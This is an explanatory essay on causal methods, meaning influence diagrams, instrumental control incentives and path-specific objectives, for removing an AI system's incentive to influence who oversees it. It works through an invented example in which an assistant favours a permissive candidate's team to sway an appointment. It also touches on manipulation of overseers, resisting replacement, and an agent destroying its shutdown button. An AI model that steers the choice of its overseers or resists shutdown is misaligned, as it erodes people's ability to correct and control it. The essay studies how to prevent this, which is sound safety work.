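# Causal methods for stopping an AI system from influencing who oversees it

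## What is to be blocked, and the causal ideas needed

An AI system's overseers are the people with authority to instruct it, judge its conduct, correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Its roster is the set of overseers at a given time. A system that does useful work inside an organisation can affect the roster without being asked to, because its work can help people's careers and organisations choose overseers partly on their careers. Causal methods model this influence as a chain of causes and effects, and adjust the system's objective so that effects passing through the roster add nothing to its score. Researchers developed most of these methods for other problems, such as recommender systems that shift their users' tastes and agents that tamper with their own reward. Very little published work applies them to the choice of overseers, so most claims about that use extrapolate from results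 on other problems.

### Overseers, and three ways to change oversight

Several groups oversee a leading AI system. The developer's staff work most closely with it, setting its tasks, reviewing its output and training its next version. The company's board hires and dismisses the executives who decide on training and release. Outside evaluators judge the system's conduct and publish what they find. Government officials may gain a larger role. The Decoder reported that in June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed giving a government agency the power to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk, in a scheme modelled on aircraft inspection.

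Suppose a head of oversight stops every long-running agent at six in the evening, and an AI system would score better if its agents ran all night. Argument or flattery could change the head's mind (the persuasion route). Someone who dislikes the rule could replace the head (the appointment route). Or the head could stay and keep the same opinions while control of the off switch moves to another department (the powers route).

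Causal work on AI incentives has mostly addressed persuasion or something close to it. For instance, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) restates Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced system would manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward as an incentive to control the overseer's behaviour. The appointment route needs separate treatment because safeguards against the other two routes can all miss it. If a newly appointed head has sincerely held her views for years and her post has the same powers as before, a reviewer looking for deception will find none, and an audit of permissions will find no change.

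Proposals for making AI systems accept correction tend to assume that the overseer has already been chosen. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, want models whose one overriding aim is to empower "designated human principals" to guide, correct and control them. A principal is the person whose instructions the system should follow. Potham and Harms suggest certification programmes for principals, which makes the choice of principal a matter for human institutions, and they leave systems with several principals to later research. But a system could faithfully serve whoever holds the post and still have influenced who was chosen through its earlier work. A model trained as they propose might not do this if the present principal chooses the successor, because influencing the decision would take some of that choice away from the present principal. If a board or a ministry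 chooses, it is much less clear whether the model would refrain.

Some cases could fit more than one route. An assistant that flatters an appointments committee changes minds, but the case belongs to the appointment route because the effect on oversight is a change in who holds the post. Adding two members to a five-person safety board changes who sits on it, while removing the board's veto changes its powers.

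### Why this is a practical matter in 2026

AI systems now do much of the work on which their overseers' careers depend. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. In a March poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

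Claude's contribution to research is harder to express as a percentage. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents built on Claude worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

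These are a company's figures about its own product, and none of them concerns promotions, so the effect on careers is an inference, though a small one. If two equally able researchers want the same post, and the assistant multiplies one's output by four and the other's by three, the first has a third more to show the committee. This could happen without anyone planning it, and people might not notice. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system partly by human oversight that is much less frequent than the system's actions. Such a system makes most decisions about effort, including whose request gets more of it, between checks.

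Outside evaluators are moving closer to the same dependence. In September 2026 Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools, and may publish without prior approval apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In December the blogger thezvi objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs had let evaluators in without giving them the full access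 promised.

Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which protects them from one source of bias. But if their internal tools include Claude, the system they are evaluating also influences how good each evaluator's work looks, and so perhaps who leads the next team.

### The causal vocabulary

A small example from Everitt and colleagues is enough to introduce the terms. A website shows a user either political or apolitical posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect how much the user clicks.

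A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For a user who is shown posts, the arrows run from posts to opinions, from posts to clicks, and from opinions to clicks. The arrows never form a loop. Leaving an arrow out is also a claim about cause and effect. Here, the lack of an arrow from clicks to opinions means that clicking cannot change what the user thinks within the period the graph covers.

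Behind the arrows stand functions. Each variable takes its value from its direct causes plus one outside factor, which represents everything the model leaves out (the user's mood, say). All the chance in the model sits in these outside factors, and they are independent of one another. Such a model makes two kinds of question precise:

- An **intervention** sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its function with a constant, while every other function stays as it was. The notation is do(posts = political). Intervening differs from observing. People with finished projects get promoted, but people whom everyone expects to be promoted also attract good colleagues, who finish projects. Counting how often the two go together cannot separate these. Giving someone a finished project and watching what follows can.
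- A **counterfactual** asks what would have happened in the same case under a different choice. The outside factors keep the values they had in that case, and only the choice changes. This user, in this mood, clicked on a political post: would the same user have clicked on an apolitical one?

A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. Posts affect clicks directly and also through the user's opinions, which are the mediator. To isolate the mediated effect, one can ask how much a user would click on an apolitical post if the user held the opinions that political posts would have produced. This is a nested counterfactual, because the answer to one "what if" (the opinions) becomes an input to another (the clicks). No website could run this as an experiment on a single user. For the roster, the matching question is how well a system would score if it acted one way but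 the appointment came out as though it had acted another way.

An agent makes decisions; here the agent is the recommender. Utility is the number its designers use to score those decisions, in this case clicks. A policy is a rule that assigns a decision to everything the agent might observe before deciding. An optimal policy has the highest expected utility, which is the average utility over all values of the outside factors, weighted by their probability. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that marks which nodes are decisions and which are utilities.

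### Ana and Ben

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company is about to choose a head of oversight for its AI assistant. The candidates, Ana and Ben, each lead a team that uses the assistant. Before the appointment, the assistant makes one choice between doing nothing, helping all the company's teams evenly, and favouring Ana's team.

| Assistant's action | Present task value | Chance that Ana gets the post | Chance that Ben gets the post |
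|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Help all teams evenly | 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Favour Ana's team | 8 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The assistant keeps working after the appointment. The later value to its objective is 20 if Ana holds the post and 10 if Ben does. The assistant's utility is present task value plus later value.

Suppose the objective scores Ana higher because she plans to let the assistant take on more kinds of work, so that it completes more tasks. Her higher score doesn't make her the better overseer. Ben's caution may be exactly what the company needs, and the objective would still score him ten points lower.

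Helping the teams evenly also raises the probability that Ana is appointed, from 0.50 to 0.55, perhaps because her team has more of the sort of work that the assistant does well. This small shift is harder to deal with than the large one from favouring Ana's team. Most people would call favouring her team interference, and it yields two points less present value than helping evenly. Ruling out helping evenly would lose the company all ten points of useful work, and whether a shift of 0.05 counts as influence depends on the baseline, the course of events used for comparison.

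The chances in the table describe interventions. If we set the action to "favour Ana's team" and leave everything else alone, Ana gets the post in 80 cases out of 100. The chances do not settle counterfactuals, such as whether Ana would still have got the post if the assistant had done nothing, given that it favoured her team and she got it. We could complete the model by treating the committee's leaning as a single outside factor, a random draw between 0 and 1, where Ana wins whenever the draw falls below her chance. Draws below 0.50 then give her the post either way, and draws between 0.50 and 0.80 give it to her only if the assistant favours her team. So three in eight of her wins with favouring (0.30 out of 0.80) depend on what the assistant did. If the committee's leaning under one action were independent of its leaning under the other, the share would be one half. Both versions produce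 the same table, so the table alone cannot show whether an assistant decided a particular past appointment.

### Three aims that people confuse

"Keep the assistant out of the appointment" could mean at least three things, and a system can meet one while failing another.

**No incentive.** The agent has no instrumental control incentive on the roster, because no part of its score depends on utility gained through who gets the post. An incentive in this sense is a property of the objective and the causal graph, not a state of mind. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats an agent as influencing something intentionally when it has an incentive over that thing and does influence it, whatever its inner workings. An agent without the incentive can still have the effect. An assistant scored only on present task value would help all teams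 evenly, and Ana's chance would still rise to 0.55. The paper reports the same effect in a simulated recommender, where even a policy that picked topics at random made users' preferences drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

**No effect** means that Ana's chance is the same as it would have been otherwise. If "otherwise" means that the assistant does nothing, only doing nothing qualifies among the three actions. But a more inventive assistant could help everyone and then give Ben's team a little extra help until Ana's chance returned to 0.50. It would meet the requirement even though it had steered the appointment on purpose.

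**A fixed roster** is the aim of keeping the present overseers in place, or of holding the odds where they stand. It is the worst of the three aims for human control, though "don't let the AI change who is in charge" can easily become this aim when someone writes it as a target. If the company wanted to dismiss its current head of oversight, an assistant with this aim would have a reason to get in the way. If Ben's team had an excellent quarter through its own efforts, the assistant would have a reason to prop up Ana's. This aim therefore gives the agent an incentive to influence who oversees it, which is the incentive the first aim removes.

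Farquhar and colleagues want an agent to have no incentive to influence a given state, which they distinguish from trying not to influence it and from trying to keep it constant. In their toy experiment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push the person into a river. A standard agent does so. When Farquhar and colleagues instead score the agent as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, however, the agent uses the short path. It has no incentive to push the person in or to prevent them from falling in.

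Their paper doesn't discuss appointments, so applying the idea to them is an extension. An assistant built the same way would make no effort to get Ana the post. If the company chose her for its own reasons, the assistant would take on the wider range of work she allowed. If the company later replaced her with Ben, the assistant would have no reason to resist.

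## Drawing the diagram and testing for an incentive

A causal influence diagram is a quick way to check whether an AI system could gain by influencing who oversees it. To draw one, you need to know how an organisation divides up work and fills its posts, but you don't need any numbers. The check is good at ruling out an incentive but much worse at identifying which incentives matter, because useful work affects careers in most organisations.

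### The procedure

For Ana and Ben's company, the steps are:

1. Choose the decision to examine. In this case it is how the assistant divides its effort before the appointment.
2. List what lies between that decision and the appointment: the teams' project results, and the candidates' records, which are whatever the committee sees of those results.
3. Add the appointment rule, meaning the criteria and procedure that the committee uses.
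4. Add the roster, then the instructions that the new overseers will give. Instructions include permissions, such as Ana's plan to let the assistant take on more kinds of work.
5. Add the utility nodes. The example has two, present task value and later value, and the assistant's score is their sum.
6. Draw the arrows.
7. Look for a directed path (a route that follows the arrows forwards) from the decision through the roster to a utility node.

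Two paths lead from the decision to utility:

- decision → project results → present task value
- decision → project results → candidates' records → roster → instructions → later value

The second path passes through the roster, so the test is positive.

In the example, an arrow leads from the appointment rule to the roster, and no arrow leads into the rule. If the committee asked the assistant to draft the job specification, the diagram would need an arrow from the decision to the rule. If the assistant summarised the candidates' files, the diagram would need an arrow from the decision directly to the records. People may forget these arrows because the tasks seem clerical.

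If the company chooses another head next year, that appointment needs its own roster node, because this year's head will influence next year's records and arrows cannot form a loop.

### What a path proves

In Everitt and colleagues' definition, every node in a causal influence diagram is a decision, utility or structure node. No arrow leaves a utility node. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

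A structural causal influence model adds to the diagram the functions behind the arrows and the outside factors, with their probabilities. Only the decision has no function, until the agent completes the model by selecting a policy. Many models with quite different numbers can fit the same diagram.

The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive uses a nested counterfactual. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, and everything responds as usual except one variable, X. That variable takes the value it would have had under some alternative decision, d. Call the resulting utility U(X_d). The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

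E[U(X_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

where E means the expected value and the observations are what the agent knows when it decides. Informally, the agent's decision makes a difference to its score by way of X.

The path test relies on the theorem that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node through X. "Admits" means that at least one model compatible with the diagram has the incentive.

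A path can be missing in two ways, and either one rules out the incentive. If the decision cannot affect X, then X takes the same value under d as it would anyway. If X cannot affect utility, then changing X does not change the score. In both cases the two expected values are equal, whatever the numbers.

For the other direction, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) constructs a model for any diagram that has a path. The decision is 0 or 1, and each variable on the path copies the one before it, so utility equals the decision. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the variables after it copy that 0 and utility is 0.

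If the diagram is right and has no path, the agent has no incentive, but a path shows only that some set of numbers for the diagram would produce an incentive. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which analyses an agent and a person who can veto its conduct, likewise warns that the criterion does not show that a particular policy has an incentive or exploits one.

### Solving the example

An ordinary maximiser picks the action with the highest total utility, with no adjustment for effects on the roster. Helping all teams evenly gives the assistant 10 now and 0.55 × 20 + 0.45 × 10 = 15.5 later, a total of 25.5. Favouring Ana's team gives 8 now and 0.80 × 20 + 0.20 × 10 = 18 later, a total of 26. Doing nothing gives a total of 15. The assistant therefore favours Ana's team, giving up 2 points now to gain 2.5 later through the appointment.

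There is an incentive under the definition. If the assistant favours Ana's team but the appointment comes out as though it had helped evenly, its expected utility is 8 + 15.5 = 23.5 instead of 26.

The next table keeps the actions and probabilities and varies only how much each candidate is worth to the objective.

| Assistant's action | Total if Ana is worth 20 and Ben 10 | Total if Ana is worth 17 and Ben 13 | Total if both are worth 15 |
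|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Help all teams evenly | 25.5 | 25.2 | 25 |
| Favour Ana's team | 26 | 24.2 | 23 |

When both candidates are worth 15, the assistant helps them equally and expects 25 whoever gets the post. The incentive is gone, but the graph is unchanged. Ana and Ben may still give different instructions, but those instructions have the same value under the objective.

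When Ana is worth 17 and Ben 13, the assistant also helps evenly, yet it still has an incentive. If the appointment came out as though the assistant had favoured Ana's team, it would expect 26.2 points instead of 25.2. The incentive is too weak to change its behaviour. Favouring Ana's team loses 2 points and raises her chance of being appointed by 0.25, so the assistant gains overall only if Ana is worth over 8 points more than Ben.

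### Why the test flags almost every deployment

The path is absent only if at least one of its links is missing: the assistant's work doesn't affect results, the committee doesn't see the results or ignores them, or the new head's instructions don't affect the assistant's score. Most organisations want their AI systems to be useful and want to promote people partly on results, so most will have the path. The test would flag a coding assistant, a research assistant and probably one that only schedules meetings.

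Filling in the numbers hardly changes this if the answer is still only yes or no. In the example, the incentive disappears when Ana and Ben are worth exactly the same to the objective, which would rarely be true of two real candidates. Carey points out that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when a graph admits one. He suggests that mathematicians might find an answer using the kind of argument that shows that variables connected in a graph are almost always statistically dependent.

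The size of an incentive matters much more for appointments. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results cannot be used to compare the strength of incentives. The graphical test gives the same result for an assistant that shifts Ana's chance by 0.05 through ordinary help as for one that shifts it by 0.30.

The graph also does not separate acceptable influence from interference. In the diagram in *The Veto Variable*, the agent's conduct affects what the veto-holder observes, which affects the veto and then the outcome. This directed path through the veto exists even if the agent behaves well and the veto-holder sees its conduct accurately. The paper represents manipulation with another arrow, directly from the agent's policy to what the veto-holder observes. Ana and Ben's diagram has no equivalent arrow to add, because helping evenly and favouring Ana's team both affect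 the appointment through the same results and records.

A positive result is still of some use because the path shows which links a company could change. For example, the company might hide from the committee which results had the assistant's help, or switch to a path-specific objective that doesn't count later value that comes through the roster.

### How a diagram can mislead

If the diagram is missing an arrow, the test can miss a real incentive. Everitt and colleagues note that their method requires knowledge of the causal structure, and that this is easier to get than it sounds because much of it follows from how the designers built the agent and its objective. For the roster, this is true only of the two ends of the path, since the designers know what the assistant can do and what counts toward its score. The middle depends on how a company actually promotes people, which may be affected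 by who presented to the board or whose project a director liked. A diagram copied from the official promotion procedure would omit these influences.

Observing what happens can't always show that a diagram is missing an arrow. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues describe a model in which a decision is either 0 or 1, a variable X copies it, and utility is X plus the decision. A second model leaves out the arrow from X to utility and sets utility to twice the decision. In both models, utility is 0 when the decision is 0 and 2 when it is 1, so they fit the data equally well under every policy. But if we hold X at 0 while the decision is 1, utility falls to 1 in the first model and stays at 2 in the second, so only the first has an incentive on X.

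The same problem could arise in a company where the team that gets the most help always supplies the next head. Later value might rise because the new head allows more work, or because the help gave that team a lasting advantage, and the company could not tell which from its records. Cases in which that team's candidate dropped out for unrelated reasons would be more informative, because the team would have received the most help without supplying the head.

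The choice of variables also matters. If a single "team performance" node covers both results and records, the diagram cannot represent a reform that hides some results from the committee. If the roster node covers only the head of oversight, the test will miss an effect on the board. Carey's version of the theorem applies to sets of variables and requires a path through only one member of the set, so one test can cover every oversight post.

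Deciding what to treat as the agent is a harder problem. Carey, crediting Paul Christiano, gives the example of Q-learning, a method in which a system learns to estimate the reward that each action will bring. If we model the whole system as an agent that seeks reward, the future state of the world lies on a path from its decision to its utility. If we instead treat only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate as the agent, its utility is that estimate. The estimate depends on the present state and the action, so the future state is no longer on the path. Both diagrams describe the same physical system, and Carey warns that the system's influence on the future may still be finely tuned to its objective.

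An assistant could favour Ana's team in this way. If it ranks its options by an estimate of long-run task value, learned from past data in which permissive managers led to more completed tasks, the estimate already includes the benefit of her appointment. A diagram that stopped at the estimate would show no path through the roster.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, solve a version of this puzzle for actor-critic systems, in which an actor chooses actions with high predicted reward and a critic adjusts the predictions to match the rewards that follow. The test finds no incentive for either part to influence the state of the world. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a simpler diagram, with one agent that maximises the actual reward, reproduces the two-part system's behaviour, including how it responds to interventions. In that diagram,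 the path through the state reappears. It therefore seems sensible, for overseer selection, to test the trained system as a whole, including whatever produces its scores.

### Several decisions

The theorem covers one decision, but a working assistant makes thousands. The usual solution is to fix a policy for the later decisions, which turns them into ordinary structure nodes and leaves one decision to analyse. Farquhar and colleagues fix the policy that the agent currently expects its future self to follow.

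The later values of 20 and 10 in the example rest on an unstated assumption that, after the appointment, the assistant will do all the work the new head permits. If it did the same limited set of tasks under either head, the two values might be equal, in which case the present incentive would vanish. Anyone who applies the test with numbers should therefore state which later policy they assumed.

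An agent's incentive at one decision can depend on what it does at another. Carey illustrates this with a lock that opens on the digits 9, 9. The agent sets each digit in a separate decision and receives a reward of 1 if the lock opens. If the first digit is 9, the agent has an incentive on the second digit. If the first is 8, it has none, because the lock will stay shut whatever the second digit is. Carey therefore distinguishes incentives that exist under every policy from those that exist only under some, and does the same for optimal policies. He proves that one graphical check, which treats every other decision as a chance event and looks for a path, can rule out all of these incentives. A negative result therefore still holds in problems with several decisions.

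*MONA* (2025) applies the theorem to one action at a time. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. A MONA agent optimises each action for its immediate reward plus an approval score, and has a control incentive only on the immediate state, that reward and that score. It would have no incentive to control the appointment if that comes several steps later. But the people who give the approval could still prefer actions that help their own candidate.

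*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) uses an older concept, strategic reliance, that helps identify which later decisions affect the analysis. One decision relies on another if changing the rule for the second can change which rule is best for the first. For example, how the assistant divides its effort today relies on how it will use its permissions after the appointment.

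A single check at deployment can also miss influence that builds up over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who repeatedly chooses between a hard, valuable task and an easy one while an AI adviser sends messages. The person ignores the adviser at first, so its influence starts at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each later message is acceptable on its own, but the adviser's influence still grows, and it grows further when the adviser's objective gives more weight to the future. It levels off at one third when each round counts 0.6 times as much as the one before, and at about 0.99 when each round counts 0.99 times as much.

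That model concerns persuasion, but appointments could accumulate similarly. Slightly better results might make someone a team leader this year, a credible candidate next year and head of oversight the year after. A diagram covering only the current quarter would not include the appointment as head of oversight.

### Several agents

So far we have treated the candidates and the committee as part of the environment. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes the step from influence diagrams to multi-agent diagrams, which represent other people's choices as decisions that respond to the agent's. According to Carey, adding other agents could change the result in either direction. Assuming that the others also act in their own interest limits what they might do, which could rule out an incentive that the single-agent test leaves open. But if they can observe the agent's policy and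 respond to it, the agent may have routes of influence that the original graph does not contain.

Candidates for an oversight post could create such a route. If people in the company learn that the assistant does more for permissive managers, a candidate might promise it wider permissions to get its help. The assistant's policy would then have changed what candidates stand for before the assistant had done any work for them.

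Drawing the appointments committee as a single node is also an assumption. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens across five countries voting on pollution levels, and tried to predict the outcomes by treating each country as one agent. Under median voting, this method's error was 89% lower than that of always predicting the original outcome. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, its error was 9% higher. A committee that reliably settles on its middle opinion may be easier to reduce to one node than one in which a different member prevails each time.

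### Testing for intention instead

An alternative is to ask why the agent chose one action over another. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say roughly that an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good with that outcome guaranteed. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were sure of getting the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. Knowing that the car would be destroyed anyway would not change his decision, so he did not intend to destroy it.

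In the original Ana and Ben example, suppose that helping evenly also gave Ana a 0.80 chance of the post. Helping evenly would then be worth 10 + 18 = 28, more than the 26 from favouring her team, so by this definition the assistant intended the effect on the appointment.

The full definition also considers individual cases. The committee's leaning is again treated as a random draw. Ana wins if the draw is below 0.80 when the assistant favours her team, or below 0.55 when it helps evenly. In every 100 cases where the assistant favours her team, she wins 80, but she would have won 55 of those with even help. Compared with helping evenly, the assistant intentionally caused her appointment only in the other 25, where the draw falls between 0.55 and 0.80.

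The answer depends on which alternative we compare the action with. In the version where Ana is worth 17 and Ben 13, the assistant helps evenly. If the alternative was favouring Ana's team, it does not do so to influence the roster. If the alternative was doing nothing, the result changes. Doing nothing would be worth 25 if the 10 points of present value were guaranteed, while helping evenly is worth 25.2. The 0.2 difference comes from Ana's slightly better chance of being appointed. Ward and colleagues' definition allows an agent to have several reasons that are sufficient only together, so it counts even this small effect on the appointment as intended.

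Intention in this sense depends on the agent's beliefs, whereas the control incentive depends on how the world works. An assistant unaware that its work affected appointments could have the incentive without the intention. Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural definition of intention, which agrees with the belief-based one if the agent stays optimal when its environment changes. On the graph, however, intention and the control incentive have the same criterion, a directed path from the decision to utility through the variable. Switching to intention therefore does not reduce the number of deployments that the path test flags.

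### Carey's assessment of the approach

Carey, who helped develop these methods, considers them in his thesis a successful way to state safety problems precisely and see what different problems have in common. The work on path-specific objectives, for example, brought together concerns about user manipulation, reward tampering and interference with training data. He considers the methods at best a partial success for designing real systems, with few practical applications so far.

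One reason is that designers need causal knowledge they often lack. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, they need either the system's own model of the manipulation or a good account of how users' preferences would develop without the manipulation. Most leading AI systems do not use explicit causal models. Carey discusses a theoretical result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent must learn the causal structure of its environment to perform well across a wide enough range of changes. He doubts that this solves the problem, because real systems do not perform well under every change, and any causal knowledge they contain may be spread across millions of weights.

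The strength of an incentive is hard to measure because the definition of an incentive compares utility in two worlds that cannot both happen. The graphical test avoids this problem because it only checks whether a path exists. Carey thinks measuring strength will require either extra independence assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test.

He advises researchers to start from a specific safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and looking for applications later. He also suggests that when experimental data are plentiful, it may be better to skip the graph and calculate the property of interest directly.

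## Removing the incentive with a path-specific objective

Hiding project results from the appointments committee would break the path through the roster, but the company would then choose its overseers on worse information. A path-specific objective changes only the assistant's score. The score counts only the effects of an action that travel along permitted causal paths, so the assistant gains nothing by changing who gets an oversight post. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for things like users' preferences and political beliefs.

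### Building the objective

Designers first divide the state of the world into delicate state and robust state. Delicate state is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Robust state is everything else, and the agent may influence it freely. In Ana and Ben's company, the roster is delicate, while project results and finished software are robust.

The designers then choose a default action, such as doing nothing, and state which policy they expect the agent to follow in its later decisions. They forecast how the delicate state would develop if the agent took the default action. To score any other action, they let it have all its usual effects on robust state but put in the forecast for the delicate state. In symbols, the agent maximises

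E[U(a, Z(ā))]

where a is the action being scored, ā is the default action, Z(ā) is the course that the delicate state would take under the default, and U is total utility. An ordinary agent maximises E[U(a, Z(a))], so it gets credit for whatever its action does to the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues define the objective as the gain over the default, E[U(a, Z(ā))] − E[U(ā, Z(ā))]. The subtracted term is the same for every action, so it cannot affect the choice.

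From the present decision onwards, the designers delete every arrow into the delicate state from the agent's actions or from robust state. Deleting only the arrows from the agent's actions would not be enough, because the assistant influences the appointment only through project results. The designers keep the arrows leading out of the roster, because later value still depends on who holds the post. The edited graph has no directed path from the decision through the roster to utility, so by the path test the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the roster.

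The agent's score comes from the edited graph, but the agent acts in the real company, where all the arrows remain.

### Pearl's path-specific effect

The calculation comes from Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), which first appeared in 2001. Pearl gives the example of a lawsuit over sex discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may affect their qualifications, which in turn affect hiring, but the court is interested only in the direct influence of sex on the employer's decision. The right comparison therefore changes the applicant's sex but keeps their qualifications as they would have been without that change. Pearl calls the result the natural direct effect.

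A controlled direct effect instead holds the intermediate variable at a level the analyst picks. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works for that patient only in combination with aspirin. Without the drug, the patient would take no aspirin, so the drug's natural direct effect is zero. If the analyst fixes the aspirin at a normal dose, the drug works and the controlled direct effect is not zero.

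Holding variables constant cannot isolate an effect that passes through other variables, because those variables have to change to transmit it. Pearl's solution is to treat each arrow separately. Along permitted arrows, a variable receives the values that result from the new action, and along all others it receives the values that would have resulted from the default.

Suppose that project results, R, affect later value, V, in two ways: directly, because good software stays useful, and through the appointment, Z. If the designers cut the path through the appointment, later value becomes

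V(R(a), Z(R(ā)))

Results now enter twice, once as they are when the assistant takes the action and once as they would have been under the default.

### Scoring Ana and Ben

With "do nothing" as the default, the designers use a 0.50 chance for Ana whatever the assistant does, so the later value is 0.50 × 20 + 0.50 × 10 = 15 for every action.

| Assistant's action | Ordinary score | Path-specific score | Ana's actual chance |
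|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 15 | 15 | 0.50 |
| Help all teams evenly | 25.5 | 25 | 0.55 |
| Favour Ana's team | 26 | 23 | 0.80 |

The assistant now helps evenly, and its ordinary score is 25.5 instead of 26. Farquhar and colleagues regard this kind of loss as correct, because the designers chose the method knowing that the original reward leaves out something they care about.

The choice also no longer depends on how much more Ana is worth than Ben. If she were worth 100 and he were worth 10, an ordinary maximiser would score 90 by favouring her team and 69.5 by helping evenly. The path-specific scores would be 63 and 65, still two points apart.

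Ana's actual chance still rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and the shift could be larger. If favouring Ana's team were worth 10 points of present value and helping the teams evenly were worth 8, the assistant would favour her team for the sake of the work, and her chance would rise to 0.80.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, think that a definition of incentives should cover effects like these. Their example is an objective that rewards an agent only for behaving randomly. The agent cannot gain by changing people's preferences, but if random behaviour reliably changes them, so does optimising the objective. Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive for influence. By their definition, even the assistant that helps evenly has an incentive to influence the roster, since its best action gives Ana a better chance than inaction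 would. Farquhar and colleagues would say that the assistant has no such incentive, and that the remaining effect is safe if the roster is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at the roster are unlikely to harm it.

### Three ways to fill in the roster

Nobody can observe who would have got the post if the assistant had done nothing, so the designers need an estimate. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to make one.

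"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" describes a policy baseline as the most principled. The designers pick a policy they trust and simulate how the delicate state would develop if the agent followed it, which requires a good simulation of the whole system. A state baseline needs only a rule for how the delicate state usually changes. For the roster, the company could base this rule on its past appointments. The simplest method is a fixed state, which assumes the delicate state stays as it is now. Some earlier proposals used this method, for example by learning a model of a user's preferences, freezing it and scoring a recommender against the frozen copy. The fixed state resembles Pearl's controlled effect, and the policy baseline resembles his natural effect.

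In the example so far, all three methods would rank the actions the same way, because each gives every action the same later value. The rankings can differ when an action's value depends on who holds the post. Suppose the assistant could also spend some time preparing for the wider range of work Ana would allow. Preparing lowers the present value of even help from 10 to 9, adds 3 points later if Ana gets the post, and does not further change her chance of getting it. Suppose also that past appointments suggest a 0.30 chance for a candidate like Ana, and that the outgoing head's rules would be worth 12 if that head stayed.

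| How the designers fill in the roster | Help evenly | Favour Ana's team | Help evenly and prepare for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline: Ana's chance is 0.50, as if the assistant did nothing | 25 | 23 | 25.5 |
| State baseline: Ana's chance is 0.30, as in past appointments | 23 | 21 | 22.9 |
| Fixed state: the outgoing head stays | 22 | 20 | 21 |

All three methods remove the assistant's reason to favour Ana's team, but only the policy baseline leads it to prepare for her. With a fixed state, the assistant plans as though no appointment were coming, so it may be unprepared for whoever is appointed.

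Whichever method the designers use, the estimate must not depend on anything that the agent's action affects. A company could easily break this rule by accident if it updated its forecast of the appointment halfway through the quarter, using project results that the assistant had already influenced. Favouring Ana's team would then raise the forecast and therefore the score. If the update reflected her whole gain, the scores would return to 25.5 for helping evenly and 26 for favouring her team. The company should therefore settle the forecast before the assistant starts work.

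Farquhar and colleagues add that the estimate must not depend on the policy the agent is currently learning, because the standard proofs that training will converge would then not apply.

### Taylor's earlier proposal

The basic idea is older than the 2022 paper. Jessica Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016) credits it to Chris Olah and gives a formal version. Taylor's example is an agent that maximises a reward signal but ignores any effect it could have by rewriting the program that issues the reward.

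Taylor's version uses the agent's own policy, rather than a separate default action, to forecast the excluded variable. A policy is optimal if no other policy would do better against the forecast it produces. In the example of Ana and Ben, Ana's chance is 0.55 if the assistant helps evenly. Using that chance for every action gives 15.5 for doing nothing, 25.5 for helping evenly and 23.5 for favouring her team, so helping evenly is still best.

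Other cases turn out worse, as one of Taylor's own examples shows. An agent has four options:

- shut down immediately;
- press its own shutdown button and then shut down;
- make ten paperclips, after which people press the button;
- destroy the button and make nine paperclips.

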